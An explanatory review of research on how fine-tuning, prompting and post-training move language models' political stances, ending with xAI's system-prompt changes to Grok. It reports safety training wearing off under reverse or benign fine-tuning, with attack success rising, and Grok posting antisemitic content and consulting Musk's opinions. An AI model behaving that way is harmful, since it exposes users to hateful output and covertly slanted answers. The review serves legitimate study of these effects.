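*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* provides the clearest evidence that a small amount of training can move many political stances. The researchers wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base, and had Claude Opus 4 write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each. In the right-leaning answer about the tax base, Claude argued for taxing consumption and warned that taxes on capital discourage investment. In the left-leaning answer, it argued for taxing capital income and wealth. In the balanced answer, it weighed efficiency against fairness and administrative cost. All three are in dry academic prose, and the researchers told Claude to avoid political parties, politicians and culture-war topics.

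The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, with four passes through the data. They then asked the copies about other subjects, five times per question. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning), with 0.5 as neutral. The shift on each question is the change in its average score:

$$\Delta = \bar{s}_{\text{after}} - \bar{s}_{\text{before}}$$

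where s̄ is the average score over the repeated answers before or after the fine-tuning. A positive shift is a move to the left. The table gives the average shift for some of the ten topics and for control questions about hobbies and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious.

| Topic | Right-leaning data | Balanced data | Left-leaning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
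| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Education | −0.21 | −0.06 | +0.19 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Average of all ten topics | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Control questions | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

Training on answers about taxes and regulation changed the model's views on prisons and schools. It also changed everyday preferences about shopping, work and food, but barely affected answers to the control questions. The training didn't damage the model in any obvious way, since its accuracy on school-level maths problems stayed within one percentage point of the original.

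The judge in these tests was GPT-4.1 itself, so the researchers scored the answers again with three other models. The new scores nearly always agreed on the direction of a shift but differed on its size. Depending on the judge, the average rightward shift was between 0.14 and 0.21, and the average leftward shift was between 0.15 and 0.24.

Two tests without a judge gave similar results. In 159 forced choices, GPT-4.1 picked the left-leaning option 70% of the time before training, 42% after the right-leaning data and 86% after the left-leaning data. The researchers also compared the models' answers to 1,506 real survey questions with American voters' answers. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the original model's answers were 0.047 closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The right-leaning data reduced that gap to 0.008, and the left-leaning data raised it to 0.072.

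The spread in the survey also varied by topic. On a set of gun-policy questions from 2020, the left-trained copy was closer to Democrats by 0.21, and the right-trained copy was slightly closer to Republicans. On questions about race in America, the two copies were almost identical.

### What determines the size of the shift

The researchers compared fine-tuning with a much smaller intervention, placing five of the training answers in the prompt. They told the model to keep the same style and values on all topics, "not just economics". On economics, the examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. The right-leaning examples moved the score by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for fine-tuning, and the left-leaning ones moved it by +0.17, compared with +0.24.

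On other topics, five left-leaning examples in the prompt produced about three-quarters of the effect of fine-tuning, while five right-leaning examples produced almost none. On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples even moved the model slightly to the left. The researchers recommend such prompts as an inexpensive way to preview which way fine-tuning will move a model, but their figures support this much better for left-leaning data than for right-leaning data.

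This comparison also varies the number of examples, since the prompt had five and the fine-tuning had 200. Putting many more of the answers in the prompt would help separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of seeing more examples.

The next table compares several doses by their average shift across the ten topics. All except the first are fine-tuning runs on GPT-4.1.

| Dose | Right-leaning version | Left-leaning version |
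|---|---|---|
| 5 economics answers in the prompt | −0.01 | +0.15 |
| 62 answers on business and finance | −0.13 | +0.15 |
| 100 short answers on musical taste | −0.22 | +0.15 |
| 147 right-leaning or 92 left-leaning think-tank texts | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| 200 economics answers | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| The same 200 answers mixed with 200 general ones | −0.02 | +0.10 |

The number of training examples doesn't reliably predict how far a model's political stances will move. The music answers express a preference for country over hip-hop, or the reverse, usually in a sentence or two. They contain roughly a tenth as much text as the economics answers, yet the right-leaning version moved the model at least as far. The quantity of examples seems to matter less than what they imply about the person giving them. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that two ordinary training collections moved the same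 model's stance on immigration differently.

Training on texts from think tanks such as the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress shows that the effect doesn't depend on machine-written data. These texts are a weaker test of whether the effect spreads beyond the training material, though, because they are openly political and cover some of the same topics as the test questions.

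Adding general answers about coding and everyday tasks to the training data halved the leftward shift and nearly eliminated the rightward one. The researchers suggest that the rightward shift weakened more because it goes against GPT-4.1's existing lean. The general answers also came from GPT-4.1, so they may have reinforced its default way of answering. Either way, moving this model right across many topics takes a higher proportion of political examples in the training data than moving it left.

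Researchers came closer to a true dose-response curve with Google's Gemma 3 12B by keeping the data the same and changing only the amount of training. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Four passes through the left-leaning economics answers moved the model by +0.073, and eight passes moved it by +0.087. For the right-leaning answers, the shifts were −0.035 and −0.039. Four passes produced most of the shift seen after eight, although one run per setting is too few to establish the shape of the curve.

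### What the balanced answers did

Training on balanced economics answers most resembles neutrality training. It moved GPT-4.1 to the right by 0.05 on average, which the researchers take as a sign that balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with the model's starting point.

The model may instead have learned to be balanced on other subjects too, which would explain the scores at least as well. It averaged about 0.58 across the ten topics before training and about 0.53 after, near the neutral point. It shifted most on the topics where it had started furthest left. Its score fell from about 0.65 to 0.54 on criminal justice and from about 0.63 to 0.53 on the environment, while its score on cultural taste, which started at 0.54, hardly moved.

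The model's forced choices also changed, so a more balanced writing style can't be the whole explanation. It picked the left-leaning option 59% of the time, down from 70%. Its Political Compass scores moved from −8.4 to −3.5 on the economic axis and from −8.1 to −5.7 on the social axis. That is slightly closer to the centre than the copy trained on right-leaning answers, which scored −4.0 and −6.6.

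Training a model to write even-handedly can move its political stances, although an even-handedness test wouldn't detect the change. The model still leaned left after training. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, its agreement with the Greens fell from 86% to 78% and its agreement with the centre-right CDU/CSU rose from 37% to 48%, but the Greens remained its closest party.

Commercial neutrality training may well move political stances less. When the researchers rewrote the balanced answers in the style of an ordinary chatbot, keeping the same arguments, the average shift shrank to −0.02 and the share of left-leaning choices fell only to 66%. The academic tone of the original answers evidently accounted for much of the movement. Developers train on far more varied data, and with methods other than supervised fine-tuning, so these figures don't apply directly to Claude or ChatGPT.

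### Stances that move together

Training a model on 200 answers about economics changed its stances on crime, schools and guns as well as economics, which means that its stances are linked. Links between stances are one test of depth, and by that test the model's lean is deeper than a list of memorised answers would be.

Some of these links could reflect reasons, but others look like mere bundling, as with the music data. For example, when the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to choose between physical directions, it chose starboard over port 47% of the time before training and 58% after the right-leaning economics data. After the left-leaning data, its choice of "right" over "left" fell from 45% to 36%. Choices between east and west didn't change, so the researchers suspect a shallow association between words.

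The links between stances also help explain why so little training can change the whole package. If a model represents many of its stances as positions along a single left-right dimension, training only has to move the model along that dimension to change them all. Moving ten stances with a small amount of training therefore doesn't show that each would be easy to move separately. To measure how firmly a model holds one stance, researchers would have to reverse it while keeping the others fixed, and record how much more training that took.

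Zhang and colleagues looked for the physical basis of the package in four models with between 3 and 8 billion weights. They trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model on each of the six topics in Chen's collection. They then compared the activity of individual neurons, the small units that make up the network, while both versions processed the same text. Their score for neuron i is

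$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}(j) - a_i^{\text{left}}(j)\right)^2}$$

where a_i(j) is the neuron's activity at word fragment j and T is the number of fragments. A high score means that the neuron behaves very differently in the two versions. About 4.35% of all neurons had high scores on all six topics, and only about 0.65% had high scores on particular topics alone.

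To test whether the shared neurons affect what a model writes, Zhang and colleagues copied the activity of those neurons from a right-leaning version of the model into the original as it answered questions. The original's answers moved right on all the topics. Copying the activity of topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on the topic those neurons were tied to.

Zhang and colleagues also froze the shared neurons during training, so that the neurons' weights couldn't change. The model's stance on the trained topic still moved, but its other stances moved less. They report a reduction of about 20%. For Llama 3.1 8B, that figure seems to be the absolute fall in their measure of spread, from an average of 0.63 to 0.42, or about a third in relative terms. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce the spread.

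These neurons may not be specifically political. Most are in the network's last layers, and some may respond to tone or differ a lot between any two fine-tuned models. A stronger control would apply the same procedure to versions trained on opposing nonpolitical styles, such as formal and casual prose. Freezing the neurons left about two-thirds of the spread, so the package must depend partly on other parts of the network.

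### Telling a change of stance from noise

Narrow training doesn't always move a model in a recognisable political direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5 32B to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. Each copy saw just under 100 examples, each containing only a question and a team's name. Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

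Both copies changed in much the same way. Before training, the model put at least 95% of the probability on one number, on a scale from 0 to 9, for eight of nine questions. Afterwards, the copies' answers were much more spread out. Both showed stronger support for gun rights, a conservative position, and for abortion, a liberal one. Both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original model had answered 9 with near certainty.

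When Terry asked the copies to explain their unusual ratings, some defended them, but others contradicted themselves or said they had meant a different number. One answer about abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection." Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original tended to disclaim, or may have become less coherent. Either would change the scores a lot without giving the models a new political outlook.

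The music experiment also used about 100 short answers on a matter of taste, but those answers often gave reasons, such as a preference for lyrics that "aren't filthy". Such reasons are better clues to a person's politics than the name of a team. This is a plausible explanation for the different results, but the models, training settings and tests also differed.

Kamal and colleagues tested the placebo effect more directly. They fine-tuned four small models on four political and four neutral datasets, for tasks such as summarising and answering questions. Four models, four tasks and two axes of the Political Compass gave 32 comparisons for each kind of data. The scores changed significantly in 26 of the 32 after neutral training and in 24 after political training. Kamal and colleagues doubt that the questionnaire measures the same thing in models as in people, because people don't change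 their politics after reading mathematical formulae.

Their result is a good reason to distrust any fine-tuning study without a control, but it doesn't refute the economics experiment. The counts show how often the scores changed, not how far or in which direction. Kamal and colleagues also gave each model the questionnaire dozens of times, with different prompts and settings, which can make even a small shift statistically significant. They compared political text with neutral text, not left-leaning text with right-leaning text, so their design couldn't isolate the effect of the text's political leaning.

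Training on opposing answers to the same questions can isolate it. Let Δ_L be the average shift after left-leaning training and Δ_R the average shift after right-leaning training, with positive values meaning a move to the left. Then

$$D = \frac{\Delta_L - \Delta_R}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_L + \Delta_R}{2}$$

D is the part of the response that depends on the political direction of the data, and C is the part that both kinds of training share. For GPT-4.1's economics answers, D is 0.20 and C is zero. In Terry's experiment, the two copies moved together, so D would be close to zero on most questions, however much the answers changed.

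C isn't always noise, because a left-leaning model has little room to move further left, and that alone would make C negative. Balanced training can also have a real effect that doesn't show up in D. A placebo, such as neutral answers in the same style, is therefore still necessary.

In open-ended answers, training on right-leaning economics data moved Gemma 3 by −0.039. Scientifically accurate answers about food safety moved it by −0.032, and balanced economics answers moved it by −0.060. On this measure, the effect of right-leaning economics is hard to distinguish from the effect of any dry, expert prose. The leftward shift of +0.087 is much more convincing, because the neutral and balanced data moved the model the other way.

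The forced-choice test separated the datasets better. The share of left-leaning choices fell by 18 percentage points after training on the right-leaning economics data, 6.5 points after the balanced data and 2 points after the food safety data. So the effect seems to carry over to Gemma, but the evidence for a rightward shift comes mainly from the forced-choice test.

Forced choices also have a weakness, because models often favour whichever option comes first. The right-trained copy of GPT-4.1 picked the left-leaning option 23% of the time when it came second and 62% of the time when it came first. The order changed this copy's majority answer on 40% of the questions, compared with 18% for the original model and 4% for the left-trained copy.

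Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model is expressing indifference when it always picks the same letter, whatever the options. GPT-4o tended to pick "A" in such cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". If this interpretation is right, much of the shift after training on the right-leaning economics data was from a left-wing stance to no clear stance. On criminal justice, for example, the share of left-leaning choices fell from 96% to 51%, about what a coin toss would give.

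When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning answers in a chatbot's usual style, the result looked more like a reversal. The share of left-leaning choices on criminal justice fell to 35%, and fewer answers depended on the order of the options. Yet in open-ended answers, this version moved the model less than the academic version did. Researchers should conclude that a stance has reversed only if the model takes the new side in both orders and under different wordings, and does so more often than after placebo training.

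## What remains inside a model that sounds neutral

Balanced answers can't show whether a model has lost its political lean or only stopped expressing it, but researchers who have its weights can examine the activity inside the network. Wendy Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, did this in *The Neutral Mask* (2026) with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. She compared the base model with the assistant that Meta made from it. She concluded that post-training had left the model's partisan structure intact and had only stopped it from affecting the text, though having partisan structure isn't the same as having partisan values.

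### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Llama 3.1 8B processes text in 32 layers. At each layer, its activity at a given point in the text is a list of 4,096 numbers. A probe is a simple formula that reads one fact from such a list. To build one, researchers collect the lists for texts that they have labelled, then choose a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates the labels as well as possible. The score of a text is

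$$s = h \cdot \omega = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} h_i\,\omega_i$$

where h is the list of numbers and ω is the list of weights. Geometrically, ω is a direction, and the score measures how far the activity lies along it.

Tam built her probe in a companion paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026). She ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the assistant and trained a probe at every layer to tell Republicans from Democrats. Probes at the earliest layers did little better than chance. At layer 18, which she used for her experiments, the probe scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time.

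When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. If the probe's scores for each party roughly follow a bell curve, the gap she reports between the parties would let the probe classify about 83% of the tweets correctly. The model therefore contains more information about party than its answers reflect, but a probe can't show whether the model uses it.

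The partisan direction also combines everything that distinguishes the two parties' tweets, including topics, slogans and tone. A sparse autoencoder helps to separate these. This second network learns to rebuild each list of 4,096 numbers by adding up a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Tam's dictionary had 32,768 features, and the autoencoder could use 64 at a time. To interpret a feature, researchers read the texts in which it is most active. Tam identified five features with recognisable political content, such as progressive advocacy or attacks on the Biden administration. She notes that these labels are a reader's interpretation.

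### One model before and after post-training

Tam gave 84 prompts to the base model and the assistant. Many were unfinished sentences about politics, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and others concerned history, science or everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The base model often continued in a partisan voice, though it did not always favour the same party. It wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster and that federal diversity programmes were a good idea. The assistant described the policies or gave arguments on both sides.

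The internal activity at layer 18 changed as well:

| Measure over the 84 prompts | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest partisan score | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different features active | 706 | 244 |
| The five political features | Occasionally active | Never active |

The prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." exaggerates the contrast. It produced the base model's highest score and accounts for nearly 30% of the variance in that model's scores. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, still nearly three times the assistant's.

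A more serious doubt is whether the narrowing is specifically political. The assistant used about a third as many features as the base model across all the prompts, so its activity had become more uniform in general. Scores along a direction for formality might have narrowed just as much. The prompt format could also contribute, because chat formats put the same marker before every answer. If Tam measured the assistant's activity at that marker, different prompts would look more alike than they do in the base model. Measuring a few nonpolitical directions in both versions would show how much of the narrowing is specific to partisanship.

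The inactivity of the five political features is also less striking than it sounds. The anti-Biden feature was active on only one of the base model's prompts. A feature for social justice advocacy was active on six, but three of those were about breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. The features also remain in the assistant, since Tam had found them in its activity while it processed the tweets. They are active when the assistant reads a partisan attack, but not when it is about to describe Medicare for All.

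The partisan score is also a poor measure of the model's politics. The assistant's average score of 0.169 is more Republican than the average Republican tweet's score of 0.080, yet its answers were balanced. Tam attributes part of this offset to a feature for formal, numbered prose, which was more common in Republican tweets in her sample. Most of the offset, 0.114, is a constant in the autoencoder, which she believes reflects where congressional tweets fall on the axis. That doesn't fit her figures, because the average for all the tweets must lie between the Democratic average of −0.086 and the Republican average of 0.080, which is below 0.114. But she is right that the offset isn't evidence of right-wing politics.

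### Pushing along the partisan direction

Researchers can test whether a pattern affects what a model writes by steering the model, which means adding some of the pattern to its internal activity as it writes. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam steered both versions of Llama with single features. When she added the anti-Biden feature, the base model switched from praising diversity programmes to calling them "a joke", while the assistant still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that post-training cut the causal link between the partisan structure and the text.

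Some of Tam's evidence is weaker than this example. With the progressive feature added, the base model called abortion access "a right, not a privilege", but it had written the same words without steering. She also points out that steering shifted the partisan scores of both versions by the same amount. Adding a fixed pattern to any list of numbers changes its score by a fixed amount, so the identical shifts are not evidence of how either network responds.

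In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam pushed the assistant along the whole partisan direction, using 150 prompts, and the text did change. When she pushed the model to the left, it completed a sentence about a $15 minimum wage by citing a think-tank study of higher earnings for millions of workers, and when she pushed it to the right, it cited another think tank on the cost to the average family. It also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians. The effect wasn't always in the expected direction, since the model called expanding the Supreme Court a grave threat to democracy when she pushed it to the left. Its answers about cars and home energy didn't change.

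The two results are compatible if the size of the push matters. In *The Neutral Mask*, the strongest push along the whole direction moved the partisan score by 12, while the strongest with a single political feature moved it by less than 1.5. The assistant's text may change only when the push is large. Tam tested the whole direction as a control in that experiment, but she reports only how it changed the scores, not what the models wrote. The two papers suggest that post-training made the text less sensitive to partisan activity, but they don't support her stronger claim that it cut the link between them.

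The prompts may also have differed. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the assistant continued sentences much as a base model would, even when Tam removed the partisan direction. It completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care", whereas in *The Neutral Mask* it answered the same words with a definition. If Tam used the chat format in only one experiment, the partisan text may have come from a mode that ordinary users rarely see. She could settle this by steering both versions along the whole direction, with the same prompts and several strengths, and recording when each begins to write partisan text.

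Other evidence suggests that the link between internal activity and political answers survives in assistants. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered instruction-tuned models with a similar technique and shifted their forced-choice answers on the Political Compass test in five languages.

### Understanding partisans without being one

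Tam describes the assistant's neutrality as functional and not structural, meaning that the model writes neutrally but the internal patterns that distinguish the parties remain. But she trained the probe on the assistant alone, so it shows that a partisan direction exists after post-training, not that the base model had the same one. She warns that the base model's scores can't be read as partisan positions. On a typical prompt, only 18 of the 64 active features were the same in both versions, so post-training had reorganised much of the activity. Training a second probe on the base model would show whether the direction survived or post-training created a new one.

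Llama 3.1 8B is also a single small model. Meta used several rounds of supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation to make it a generally useful assistant, not specifically a neutral one, so its balanced tone was probably a by-product. Deliberate political training, such as Anthropic's, could change a model's internal activity in other ways. Outsiders can't check this in Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini because their weights are secret.

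A competent model can't be structurally neutral if that means nothing inside it separates Republican from Democratic text. It needs that distinction to summarise a party's platform, write a fair speech for either side or recognise that a term is loaded. A model can make the distinction without favouring either party, just as a historian can recognise a party's rhetoric from one sentence without voting for that party.

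A simplified formula separates knowledge of partisanship from a partisan preference. Suppose that a model must choose between a left-wing and a right-wing option, and picks the right-wing one with probability

$$\Pr(\text{right}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[s_R - s_L] + m\big)$$

where σ converts any number into a probability. The scores s_R and s_L measure how Republican each option looks to the network, β is the weight that the model gives to this difference, and m stands for everything else that affects the choice, such as evidence about costs. If β is zero, the model can tell the parties apart perfectly without favouring either. If β is negative, it favours options because they look Democratic. It can also lean left through m, without any regard to party. A probe measures only s.

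Removing the partisan direction makes s_R and s_L equal, so in this simplified model it changes the choice only if β isn't zero. Tam ran a similar test. She removed the direction from the assistant's activity at layer 18, but examined the text it wrote instead of forced choices. A sentence about Bernie Sanders became a bland biography, but one about repealing Obamacare leaned left and the one about Medicare for All leaned conservative. She suggests that the lean may be spread throughout the weights, that partisanship may involve more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what she removed. If any of these explanations is right, the direction that best identifies a party's tweets doesn't contain the model's whole political lean.

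Zhang and colleagues came closer than Tam to the source of a model's stances, because they looked for neurons that differed between versions of a model trained to take opposite sides. Tam looked for patterns that identify whose tweet the model is reading.

The surviving direction is therefore consistent with either a shared default or a convergent value. Steering can show what the direction can do, but not whether it shapes the model's answers without steering.

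Tam's claim that the neutrality is fragile has better support. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, a model fine-tuned on right-leaning economics answers put forward a genetic explanation of racial differences in IQ scores, which the original model dismissed. The economics answers didn't contain this claim, so it probably came from pretraining. The original model had presumably learned the claim too, without endorsing it.

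### Whether trained behaviour wears off

A stance that returns after its opposite has been trained into a model might seem to be deeper than one that stays reversed. The idea that models spring back comes largely from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call it elasticity and compare a model to springs joined end to end, one for each dataset it has learned from. When further training disturbs the model,

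$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{model} \,\|\, D_i)$$

where |D_i| is the size of dataset i and ΔD_KL is how much further the model's outputs move from that dataset. The force F is the same for every dataset, so the model moves furthest from the smallest ones. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as post-training, the disturbance moves the model about 1,000 times as far from its post-training data. The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions, but it explains how a little fine-tuning could undo post-training and leave most of pretraining intact.

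To test this, Ji and colleagues trained two small models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. The versions trained on the largest number of positive reviews began with the highest scores, fell fastest and ended up below the others. Experiments with safe and unsafe answers showed the same pattern. The rebound was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining. But the negative reviews pushed the models in the opposite direction, so this experiment doesn't show that behaviour returns by itself.

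Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the rebound occurs in both directions. Models trained to behave safely soon became unsafe again when the researchers reversed the training, and models trained to misbehave recovered just as readily. A return to earlier behaviour therefore indicates what the model had learned before, not that the behaviour was better or more reasoned.

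Their theory also predicts which training will wear off fastest. In its simplest case, the pull back is

$$-S\sum_i p_i^2 \;+\; (1-S)\sum_j q_j^2$$

where S is the probability that the model shows the trained behaviour, p_i are the probabilities of the possible next words when it does, and q_j are the same when it doesn't. Suppose that S is 0.9 and that the untrained behaviour is spread evenly over ten words. If the trained behaviour always uses one word, the pull is −0.89. If it is also spread over ten, the pull is only −0.08. In experiments with four safety datasets, the models trained on the most uniform answers did lose their safe behaviour fastest. If politics works the same way, a model that learned to start every political answer by calling the issue complex would lose its balance sooner than one that learned from varied examples.

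Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when the later training had nothing to do with safety, which comes closer to testing whether models return to their earlier behaviour. However, they used the Alpaca dataset for this stage and had already trained every model on it before the experiment began, so the models may have been returning to familiar data. Models that had undergone longer safety training also relearned the safe behaviour faster after losing it, which shows that a trace of the training remained.

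In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned existing assistants on harmless examples. Training on the examples that called for the largest changes to the weights raised the success rate of attacks on one assistant from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training on examples that called for moderate changes raised it to 5.8%. Training on the large-change examples also left the models closer to their pretrained versions. The evidence for elasticity is modest, since a Llama model trained this way remained much closer to the original assistant (a distance of 0.14) than to the pretrained model (0.51). Many of the examples also required very short answers, so part of the shift may be a change in format.

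### The missing test on political stances

No published study seems to have reversed a model's political stance, trained the model on unrelated material, and then checked whether the stance returned. Kamal and colleagues did fine-tune assistants on neutral text, and they found significant shifts in the assistants' Political Compass scores. Training on summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral by 4.3 points on the economic axis, while training on film reviews barely moved Gemma. But the researchers hadn't first reversed any stances, and they compared the results with the original assistants, not with the pretrained models.

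In the other near miss, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. Each copy was trained on a different mixture of Democratic and Republican answers. Some copies then sided almost entirely with Democrats and others with Republicans. After a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture, all 11 sided equally with both parties. When the second round instead used preference optimisation on balanced data, the copies stayed close to the leanings they had after the first round.

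This difference probably comes from the training methods and not from the depth of the stances. Let q be the share of examples that favour the Democratic answer to a question. In the ideal case, supervised fine-tuning and the preference method DPO lead to these odds of a Democratic answer:

$$\text{fine-tuning: } \frac{q}{1-q} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

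Here π₀ is the model's probability of a Democratic answer before this round, and β is now a training setting that holds the model near its starting point. With balanced data, q is one half and q/(1−q) is 1. Fine-tuning therefore moves a model that starts at nine-to-one odds to even odds, while DPO leaves it at nine to one. A stance that survives DPO on balanced data may persist only because the data favored neither answer.

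Earlier training also left traces in these experiments. Among models that ended on the Republican side after two stages of training, an intervention that Liu and colleagues call Override flipped 10% of the answers if the first stage had been neutral, but only 2% if it had been Republican. The second stage used political questions, so the study measured how well political training reverses a preference, not whether the preference would return after training on unrelated data.

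If political stances drifted back towards pretraining, they might move towards the centre. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed three base models near the American political centre and their assistant versions near strong Democrats. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found base models close to neutral and assistants further left. But Ceron and colleagues found left-leaning stances in most of the base models they tested. A central average may also be misleading, because strong views on opposite sides can cancel out. Tam's base model attacked Medicare for All and praised diversity programmes, which would average out to the centre even though the model wasn't moderate.

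A proper test could measure how much of a reversed stance comes back:

$$R = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{s_0 - s_1}$$

where s₀ is the original stance, s₁ the stance after reversal and s₂ the stance after unrelated training. If a model goes from −6 to +2 on an economic scale and then drifts to −2, R is 0.5, so half of the change has worn off. Researchers would need to give a second copy, whose stance they hadn't reversed, the same unrelated training to measure ordinary drift. They should also avoid text written by chatbots. Liu and colleagues found that models trained on another model's answers picked up its party preference even when the data contained no explicit opinion questions.

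Even a high R wouldn't prove that a stance is a convergent value, because elasticity would also restore a default the model absorbed from its pretraining text. To tell these apart, researchers would have to repeat the test on models pretrained on politically different text and see whether each drifts back to the politics of its own text or all drift to the same stances.

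## Grok, a model whose developer tried to move its politics

No researcher has yet reversed a model's politics and checked whether the original lean returned, but Elon Musk's xAI has publicly tried to move the politics of its own chatbot, Grok. xAI makes Grok in much the same way as its rivals make their models, but unlike them it openly objects to the left lean common among models. Timoneda recounts that xAI's leaders presented Grok as an alternative to "woke" assistants, and promised in 2023 to make it more neutral after an early audit found that it leaned left. If the lean is only a default, a developer this motivated should be able to remove it.

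### What xAI changed

Most of the changes that outsiders know about were to the system prompt. In February 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, discovered that someone had manipulated Grok so that it wouldn't name Musk as a spreader of misinformation, according to PolitiFact. In May, Grok began bringing up a "white genocide" in South Africa without being asked. An employee had added the subject to the prompt on their own initiative, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. xAI responded by publishing its prompts (*xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*), but it never released the altered version (Kröger and Barkett, 2025, *Don't Change My View*).

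Musk spent weeks that summer promising to overhaul Grok, which he accused of "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. Over the following days, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" views if it could substantiate them (Fortune, 2025).

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. In a statement reproduced on the website *Groks instructies*, xAI said that an update to code "upstream" of the bot had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts on X for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* adds that the update had revived an old instruction to mirror the tone and context of those posts. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model".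 If so, Grok broke a near-universal norm without any retraining.

Grok 4, which xAI released that month, sometimes searched for Musk's opinion when users asked for its own. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then looked for the company's. When one user asked Grok to choose a side between Israel and Palestine, it checked Musk's posts first, but SpaceDaily reports that it didn't cite Musk in most tests by the news agency AFP. The published prompt contained no instruction to consult him, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. So a developer can publish its prompts and still leave out an important influence on a model's politics, perhaps unknowingly.

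xAI then told Grok 4 to rely on its own analysis and not on the views of Musk, xAI or earlier versions. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that it also removed the permission to be politically incorrect, whereas The Decoder reports that xAI restored that permission on 15 July. Both may be right, because xAI used separate prompts for different versions of Grok.

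A later prompt, which *PoliticsBench* quotes, lets Grok ignore a format the user demands if a subjective political question forces a partisan answer. A model that follows this rule will often refuse a forced choice. xAI has continued to use Grok's politics to market it. Miller, a Fox News reporter, covered an update that Musk and xAI promoted as the only "non-woke" model.

### What the 2025 prompts moved

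The New York Times tested system prompts that xAI had used on different dates by adding them to Grok through its programming interface and asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. Grok wouldn't answer whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it was given the May prompt, but with the July prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

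By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved right, mainly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). With 41 questions, that means at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left.

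The leftward movement is weak evidence that Grok's social stances resist change, because the prompts never asked for conservative ones. It may show how little control Musk has over Grok's politics, as the Times suggested. But the prompts told Grok to distrust the media and tolerate political incorrectness, and neither instruction implies a position on abortion. A model could reasonably interpret them as a call for independence from authority, which fits both lower taxes and legal abortion.

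Grok's answers did change when Musk objected to a specific one. After it named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer became "low fertility rates", according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Grok's answer on the number of genders also changed from "potentially infinite" to two between 8 and 11 July, so not all its answers on social issues moved left.

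The Times also tested the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't include these prompts. The Decoder reports that its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Most of Grok's distinctive politics in July 2025 therefore seems to have come from a few lines of instructions. xAI's training up to that point had left the model politically close to its rivals.

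### Whether Grok is to the right of its rivals

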